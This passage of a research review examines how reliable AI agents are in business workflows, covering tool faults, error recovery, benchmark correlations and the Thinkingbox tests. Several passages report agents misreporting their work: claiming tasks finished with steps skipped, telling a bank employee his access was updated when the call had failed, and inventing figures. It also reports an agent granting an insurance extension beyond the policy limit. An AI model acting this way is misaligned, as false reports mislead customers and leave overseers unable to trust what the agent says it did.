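When the tools worked, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3 of the 14 models in the main comparison, at 70.4% across the general tasks and consultations. The researchers then made each service call in the general tasks fail with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Of these failures, 70% were error messages and 30% were delays of two to four seconds. At the highest setting, an agent would therefore get an error on 42% of its calls.

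Pass@3 fell slightly, but pass^3 fell steeply. Opus 4.6 went from about 81% to 77% on pass@3 and from 70.8% to 56.5% on pass^3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points, nearly twice GLM-5-Turbo's loss. Other models lost an average of 3.1 points on pass@3 and 9.3 on pass^3.

This pattern can occur even when agents are good at recovery. Suppose an agent always passes a task when the tools work, and faults make a random 7% of its runs fail. It will pass at least one of three runs 99.97% of the time, but all three only 80% of the time. The same proportional loss would take Opus from 70.8% to about 57%, almost exactly the measured result. Getting through 93% of otherwise successful runs while two calls in five return an error is impressive, but the other 7% matters to a business that needs every case handled correctly.

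The scoring also exaggerates the fall somewhat. When no tool fails, an agent gets full marks for recovery and needs 69% on completion to pass. If it recovers only half the tools that failed, it needs 81% on completion. Some runs at higher fault rates may therefore fail with completion scores that would have passed if no tool had failed.

Ye and colleagues conclude that resilience does not track baseline performance. Their main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost more than GLM-5-Turbo despite starting higher. Gemini's starting average score was higher, 76.6% to 73.8%, but its starting pass^3 was slightly lower, 55.9% to 57.1%. The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 grew least for Opus, the strongest of the three models. These results show that two models with similar baselines can differ in resilience, but three models are too few to show that baseline performance and resilience are unrelated.

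The near-maximum fault scores in the Princeton study don't contradict this. Automatic retries there meant that agents saw an error on only about 2% of calls, compared with 14% at Claw-Eval's 0.2 setting. The Princeton score is also a ratio of average accuracies, so an agent that lost 7% of its successful runs would still score 0.93, even though its pass^3 could fall by 14 points. For the refund desk, the retries matter as much as the metric, because software that automatically repeats failed calls keeps most errors from reaching the agent.

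### When nothing reports it

Visible tool errors cause few of the failures that persist. In Claw-Eval's general tasks, there were 648 cases in which a model failed the same task three times. A language model sorted these cases by cause and attributed 8.2% to a tool error that the agent never got past. It attributed more to mistakes that don't necessarily produce an error message: acting on an assumption without reading the available data (21.9%), making a valid call with a wrong value (17.6%), and declaring the work finished with required steps not attempted (14.2%).

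A few tasks contain faults that a retry can't fix. In one, the agent receives an emailed request to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people called Zhang. Only 3 of the 14 models passed all three runs, and 9 scored zero every time because they picked a Zhang without asking. In another, the to-do list has items due on days the calendar shows as fully booked, and no model passed any run. Models did better with a set of scheduled jobs where a help article explained how one fault had caused another, and 10 of the 14 passed every time.

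*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) directly compared explicit tool errors with believable but wrong tool results, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. Six models worked through 24 tasks, and in most runs the software introduced one of these faults into a single tool call.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A believable wrong value | 58.8% |
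| A correct result | 26.8% |

The agents detected three kinds of explicit error at rates within half a point of one another, even though the errors called for quite different responses. The agents seemed to react more to the presence of an error message than to its content. Asking them to check every result against what they expected made no difference, at least for the one pair of models given that instruction.

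Kraishan compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one from each of three model families. The reasoning versions reported problems 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered no better. But Kraishan judged detection by what agents wrote, so a model that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as missing it. There were also only three pairs, and one model sometimes wrote out its tool calls as plain text. The results are therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes agents less alert, but better evidence against assuming that the reasoning version is safer.

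*SilentProbe* (2026) found quiet failures in real services that agents use. A search with a category name the service doesn't recognize may return an empty list instead of an error message. This happened in 94 of 192 runs. The agent tried another term in 11 of them, such as "cybersecurity" after "information security", but never got a result. Most replies included some caution, but in 41% of cases the agent wrongly told the user that something didn't exist or wasn't there, and in 12% it made up a figure. At the refund desk, a search under an old email address could lead the agent to tell a customer that the shop has no record of the order.

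### Mistakes that agents make themselves

Faults that researchers plant may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, marked 1,403 natural errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, often within a few steps. In 172 of those recoveries, the agent showed no sign of having recognized the error. For example, it might switch back and forth between two product pages for a while and then choose the right product.

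Three of the models worked on largely the same desktop tasks:

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 61% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors as its predecessor and repaired a larger share of them, so it left a third as many unrepaired. This is the clearest evidence that a more capable model can improve on both measures, although its remaining errors may be of a different kind. GPT-5 repaired 33% of its errors, but it was tested on different web tasks and in another harness, so its figure isn't comparable.

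Errors that go unnoticed for the first few steps are much harder to catch. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs of six agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, on long tasks that often span several programs. They found the action that caused each failure and restarted the work either there or up to 25 steps later. The agent that took over was shown the earlier history as its own and was not told that it contained an error.

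No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors from any starting point, or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks when given three tries at each. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related test from a clean start, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. When a user asked for his usual salad order, Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, continued anyway, and reported at step 43 that it had finished.

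These rates are low partly because Hu and colleagues took every error from a run that failed, which leaves out the mistakes that agents fixed in time. The 52% from Duan and colleagues includes those quick repairs. The two results are consistent if agents catch many errors almost at once but few of the rest. More than half of the causes of failure were errors of planning or perception, such as taking records from the wrong year. The median error took 17 steps to become visible, and by then the relevant screenshot may be close to leaving the agent's memory, which holds the last 20 screenshots.

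### Training for recovery

Developers can teach a model to respond to explicit errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 191 unfinished runs with failed tool calls, a fair comparison that most studies lack. The version trained with reinforcement learning corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the version without it. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) trained a small model to recover from its own failed calls, which raised its recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

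*PALADIN* (2025) achieved a much larger gain, raising recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%, according to Kraishan. It inserted seven classes of tool failure into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, producing more than 50,000 examples. A model can learn standard responses to timeouts and malformed outputs because they take familiar forms, but a refund based on last year's policy has no such recognizable sign of failure.

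Hu and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 8,577 successful recoveries from real failures. The model had first produced many of these recoveries with the help of hints, but the training examples left the hints out, so it had to learn to notice errors unaided. On new tasks, it noticed 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%, and met 16.1% of the graded requirements, up from 5.0%. Its success rate from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5% on one benchmark, so it may have become better at the work in general as well as at repairing mistakes.

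Kang and colleagues found something similar in maths. Training models on solutions with more rechecking raised their accuracy by about 4 points, but only 0.3 points of that came from correcting answers afterwards. The rest came from better first answers, so training on recovery can be worth doing even when it barely improves a model's ability to correct its mistakes.

More capable models are better at repairing their own mistakes, most clearly when an error produces a message, shows up within a few steps, or is easy to check. The strongest models also introduce fewer errors into work that was already correct. Most agents, including some of the leading models of mid-2026, still miss wrong decisions that look normal, though the newest models may do better. A shop whose agent issues refunds can catch some of these errors by having ordinary software compare each refund with the order and the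 policy before any money goes out. A second model that reads the conversation is a weaker safeguard. Across the 14 models in Claw-Eval, a model judge that read the full transcripts missed 37 of the 96 safety violations that fixed rules caught.

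## Do scores on narrow tests, or on one kind of workflow, predict success on others?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A shop choosing a model for its refund desk can therefore learn something from published scores for maths, coding, science questions and office work, even though it will probably find none for refunds under its own policy. *Benchmark correlations*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two models on one test is also better on another about 77% of the time. The correlation is almost as high between benchmarks from different subjects (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same subject (0.79).

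### One number from many tests

Factor analysis is one of the two main ways researchers summarize this pattern. It looks for a hidden quantity, called a factor, that could explain why models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. When there is only one factor, a benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and that factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% (0.76²) of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

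Item response theory comes from school testing, where pupils may have sat different exams. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method finds a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fits the known scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare two models that have no test in common.

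The index uses average scores because developers seldom publish results for individual questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index. The general score therefore depends partly on which subjects people like to write tests about.

The number of factors found also depends on which models and tests are analyzed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 34 tasks that found separate but correlated abilities, including comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. It also describes another study that found a single general factor. Even a very strong general factor would not mean that a model can do everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists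 use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

### Do agent tests share the general factor?

Scores on agentic tests do track scores on other tests, but less closely than exam-style scores do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores captures about half of their variance. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, has a weight of 0.23 in that sum, not far below the 0.30 of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

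Four tests of office work, computer use and factory building in a video game are not among the dozen benchmarks with the heaviest weights in the first sum. They weigh most heavily in the second sum, where two vision tests and the hardest maths test have negative weights. Claude models scored highest on this second sum and GPT-5 scored lowest, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The second sum is only borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that these agent tests have something in common that a maths score doesn't capture.

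*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rated every model on four abilities, one of them for long agent tasks. These ratings predicted scores withheld from the analysis much better than a single index did. However, the analysis also included human test-takers, who tend to be good at visual puzzles and bad at specialist science questions, while many models are the reverse. A single index can't fit both patterns, so some of the improvement may come from differences between humans and models rather than differences among models. The data also covered only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. The researchers settled on one definition of the four abilities only after assuming that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones and that experts are at least as good as generalists.

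### A forecast that came true

In April 2026, before METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, forecast its 50% time horizon from a composite score like Epoch AI's. Donahue's data for 14 earlier models give this line:

ln(horizon in minutes) = 0.06314 × score − 4.890

The predicted horizon doubles with every 11-point increase in score. Mythos scored 186.6, so the line predicts a horizon of 16.4 hours. METR then estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The forecast 80% horizon of 2.7 hours was also close to the 3.1 hours published later.

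This is encouraging, but METR's interval is so wide that almost any sensible guess would have fallen within it. Donahue tried six curve shapes on a larger set of 19 models, and their predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. METR's interval excludes only the lowest prediction. It also includes 12 hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, so it would also have fit a forecast of no progress.

Release dates are also a problem, because newer models have both higher scores and longer horizons. Epoch AI warns that almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models with a wide spread of release dates. A line fitted to the same 14 models using only release dates accounts for 94% of the variation in (log) horizons, compared with 97.7% for the composite score. It predicts 11 hours for Mythos, which is again inside the interval. The composite score seems to add some information beyond the release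 date, but one result can't show how much.

The line was less accurate for the previous model, Opus 4.6. A line fitted to the other 13 models predicts 8.3 hours for it, while METR measured 12. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.6 specifically for long autonomous work.

METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and so are many of the tests behind the composite score. Even if coding tests accurately predict performance on coding tasks, that is weak evidence that they predict how well a model handles refunds.

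### Five businesses, 507 workflows

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark much closer to the refund desk. Its 507 tasks come from five invented organizations: an online electronics shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential cases from real companies and made up all the names and records.

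Each organization has its own databases, tools and policy. The policies range from 945 words at the shop to 3,684 at the booking company. Each task takes 1 to 19 actions. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer or employee and gives some facts only if the agent asks. To pass, a run must end with a database that exactly matches the correct one, and in 30 tasks the agent's reply must also meet a requirement. Every model attempted every task 20 times.

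| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 20.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 6.1% |
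| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 13.8% | 43.8% |

The published pass^20 is slightly too high because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that a model passed in 19 of 20 runs still counts as 0.36 of a success. The next column uses the unbiased formula, which avoids this. The two columns agree for Opus 5, although it had mixed results on 160 tasks. That could happen only if it never passed a task 17, 18 or 19 times, so the researchers probably calculated this one figure differently.

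Average success is a poor guide to dependability here. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are within a point of each other on pass@1, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi passed 94% of the tasks at least once, so it can do nearly all of them, but a business using it could seldom predict which cases would fail. Astra got the same result in every run on three-quarters of the tasks, which makes its failures much easier to predict.

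### From one business to the next

These are the pass@1 scores for each organization. The last row is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the researchers trained on similar tasks.

| Model | Shop | Hotel booking | Car insurance | Bank support | Consulting support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 50.0% | 65.8% | 70.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 68.1% | 62.7% | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 57.5% |
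| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.4% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2% | 61.8% | 50.8% | 41.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6% | 21.1% | 8.3% | 35.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.0% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 67.9% | 62.7% | 56.5% | 62.4% | 54.5% |

Kimi-K3 has the highest success rate at the shop but succeeds half as often at the bank. Someone who had tested the models only on shop orders would have picked Kimi-K3 for all five jobs, yet all the other models in the table but Opus 4.6 score higher at the bank. Opus 5 scores 31 points lower at the booking company than at the shop, compared with a drop of 8 points for GPT-5.4.

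Opus 4.6 drops the most, from 68.6% at the shop to 8.3% at the insurer, but its insurance score is the least trustworthy number in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same family, scored 54.4% on the same insurance tasks, and a chart in the same paper implies 14.7% for Opus 4.6. In a separate coding test, Opus 4.6 wrote the same program in all five attempts on 122 of 164 problems, which is very unusual at the level of randomness the researchers had requested. They say they could not verify the Claude models' settings in that test. Opus 4.6 is 14 points behind GPT-5.2 on Thinkingbox, but on CAR-bench, another test with tools and several turns, it is slightly ahead on pass^3 (58% to 53%) and about level on single runs. A configuration fault seems at least as likely to explain the low insurance score as a real inability to handle insurance.

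### Why did GPT-6 Astra score below GPT-5.4?

Astra is the newer model and is much stronger on most tests. The gap of 7 points is probably too large to be luck, since the 95% intervals barely touch. Li and colleagues ran the hosted models at medium reasoning effort wherever they could, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per response. These settings may have held Astra back, since reasoning effort made a large difference to its results on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. They didn't hold it back on short problems, as it had the highest score of the five OpenAI models in the coding test under the same settings. The model playing the customer belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, which the researchers accept could have favoured some styles of conversation.

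More than two-thirds of Astra's failures come from tasks it failed all 20 times, so they also look unlike the random slips of a weaker model. Astra may lack a skill that those tasks need, or it may read a rule differently from the answer key. In one shop task, a customer asks for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. One agent found the ticket and correctly told the customer that it was open, but failed because the policy also requires the agent to put such tickets on hold. A model that treats this request as a simple question will fail the task every time, however capable it is.

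### How the runs failed

The researchers' software put every failed run into one of four groups. These are the averages over 14 models:

| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error or failed lookup that the agent never got past | 79.9% |
| A change with the wrong result | 10.3% |
| An unfinished or contradictory ending for the user | 7.0% |
| A required change that the agent never attempted | 2.9% |

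The first figure is probably too high. The software checked for tool errors before anything else, so a run with a failed lookup and a wrong refund counts only as a tool failure. Failed lookups are common even in runs that pass. In one such run, GPT-5.4 looked up the membership of a customer who had none, got an error, and then signed the customer up correctly.

Some cases do fit the label. At the bank, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The agent's tool call returned an error with the message that he already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission and granted the new one, but instead told him it had updated his access.

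In another case, every tool call worked. A car-insurance customer asked for more time to pay, and the agent found that she had already received two extensions that year, the most her policy allowed. It noted this in the ticket but still granted a third extension and closed the case.

Anyone who read only the agent's messages would miss most failures of this kind. Among nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, 85% ended with a normal closing message. In 67%, the agent had also changed the records and its last tool response contained no explicit error. The scores may also overstate the agents' performance, because 477 of the tasks check only the database, so an agent that does the work correctly but then misinforms the customer still passes.

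### A small model with the right training

Li and colleagues also used their software to train Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. Given the margins of error, it is safer to call the two models level on average. That result is still impressive for a model small enough to run on a company's own computers.

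None of the 187 training tasks was in the test, but they used the same kind of sandbox, tools and automatic grading as the test tasks, and the paper describes no separate set of companies or policies for training. So the result shows that a model can apply what it learns from some cases to new cases of much the same kind. A business with a few hundred suitable cases of its own might well get a similar gain.

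The score rose at all five organizations, by 4 points at the shop and 15 at the bank. But all five are in the same benchmark, and the researchers report no results for the trained model on any other test, so it is unknown whether the training helped or harmed its performance on other work. They also don't report its pass^20, the share of tasks passed on all 20 attempts. That share was only 7.5% for the untrained version, against 45.6% for Astra, and a higher average score wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

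### The Berkeley exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers a much wider range of work and is meant to narrow the gap between success on benchmarks and real economic effects. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), more than 250 professionals supplied 1,490 assignments, such as building a financial model or designing a machine part. In July the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of them. Agents averaged 2.6% on the hardest group of assignments.

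Those scores are now out of date. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, published by Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%, ahead of Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. The new version has only 122 public tasks, so the rise from 26.2% reflects both better models and a different set of tasks. With so few tasks, each score has a margin of error of almost 9 points either way, and the four models' scores are too close to rank them reliably.

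General capability clearly matters across the full list of models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model that ran without reasoning, passed only 5.7%. Among strong models, scores on other workflow tests predict results here much less well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above both Astra and Kimi K3 on Thinkingbox, but here it scored 30.3%, below Kimi K3's 35.2% and well below Astra. Kimi 3.1 Pro ties for second place here, although it was far behind Astra on ShellBench. The tests used different harnesses and effort settings, which may explain part of these differences.

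Snorkel AI also lists the three best results on each of a range of other tests. GPT-6 Astra leads on financial models in spreadsheets, Grok 4.7 on insurance underwriting, Gemini 4 Argon on legal work and Muse Wonder on factory decisions. Some of these leads are tiny, and some models may not have taken every test. The harness can also make a large difference, as Astra scored 15.8% on the spreadsheet test in Codex but 7.9% in ChatGPT.

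### When a good score predicts little

A test stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right. If a benchmark in Epoch AI's formula has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, models with capabilities of 150 and 160 should score 50% and 73%. Models at 190 and 200 are just as far apart, but they should score 98.2% and 99.3%, a difference of about two answers on a 164-question test.

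Li and colleagues also gave eight of the models they tested HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems. All eight scored between 90.7% and 95.2%, while their scores on the Thinkingbox workflows ranged from 19.3% to 66.5%. OpenAI's o3-pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.4 on the programming problems and 46 points behind on the workflows. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.50, or 0.71 without the doubtful Opus 4.6 result. HumanEval+ scores therefore gave some idea of how the models would rank on the workflows, but almost no idea of how far apart they would be.

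The programming test was also a misleading guide to consistency. GPT-5.4 solved 88% of the programming problems in all five attempts, but passed only 25% of the Thinkingbox tasks in all 20 attempts. Succeeding 20 times in a row is harder than succeeding five times, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

*APTBench* (2025) found that scores on general knowledge, maths and short coding problems had converged and no longer predicted agent scores well. Harder tests can also become too easy to measure further improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves its successor almost no room to score higher.

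How well one score predicts another depends as much on the range of models compared as on the test. Across the 14 models in Thinkingbox's main results, some of which pass only about 5% of tasks, the rank correlation between shop and insurance scores is 0.81. Among the eight with the best averages, it is 0.36. Eight is a small sample, and selecting models by their averages itself lowers the correlation somewhat. But buyers usually choose among the best few models, where the correlation is weaker, so a general score is much more reliable for ruling out a bad model for the refund desk than for picking the best one.

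Developers can also train for particular tests, which Epoch AI says can make its index overestimate a model's capability. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. Training for one kind of work is legitimate, but it can likewise make scores on that work overestimate how well a model will do other work. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the other, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one.

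Both explanations fit the benchmark data about equally well, but they lead to different predictions for a shop with an unusual returns policy. If there is one underlying ability, a stronger model should handle the policy better even without training on anything similar, whereas it may do no better if the abilities are separate. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. The trained Qwen model is also evidence for separate abilities, because a little practice at this kind of work brought it level with a far more capable model. Neither is strong evidence, and both explanations are probably partly right.

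Separate indices can show how a model's ability differs between subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155, which is better at maths than its general score implies. Epoch AI has indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, the subjects with plenty of tests.

Finally, a workflow may need skills that the narrow test doesn't measure. HumanEval+ gives the model the whole problem in one message, so it can't show whether a model asks for a missing order number, reads the policy before acting, or leaves other records alone. Where the skills do overlap, it is reasonable to expect narrow tests to be informative. *PACE* (2026) argues that a well-chosen set of short questions might stand in for an expensive agent test of software repair, because that work takes planning, writing code and checking it, and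 cheaper tests already measure all three.

Most composite scores also add skills together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. But a refund case often needs every skill at once, so one weak skill can make it fail, just as one hard step can make a long job fail. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried a formula in which a test needs all its skills together, but the calculation did not converge with so little data.

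The agent that granted the third payment extension could surely do the arithmetic needed to apply a limit of two, so a harder maths test would not have caught its mistake. Testing it on a few insurance cases with a limit in the policy might have.
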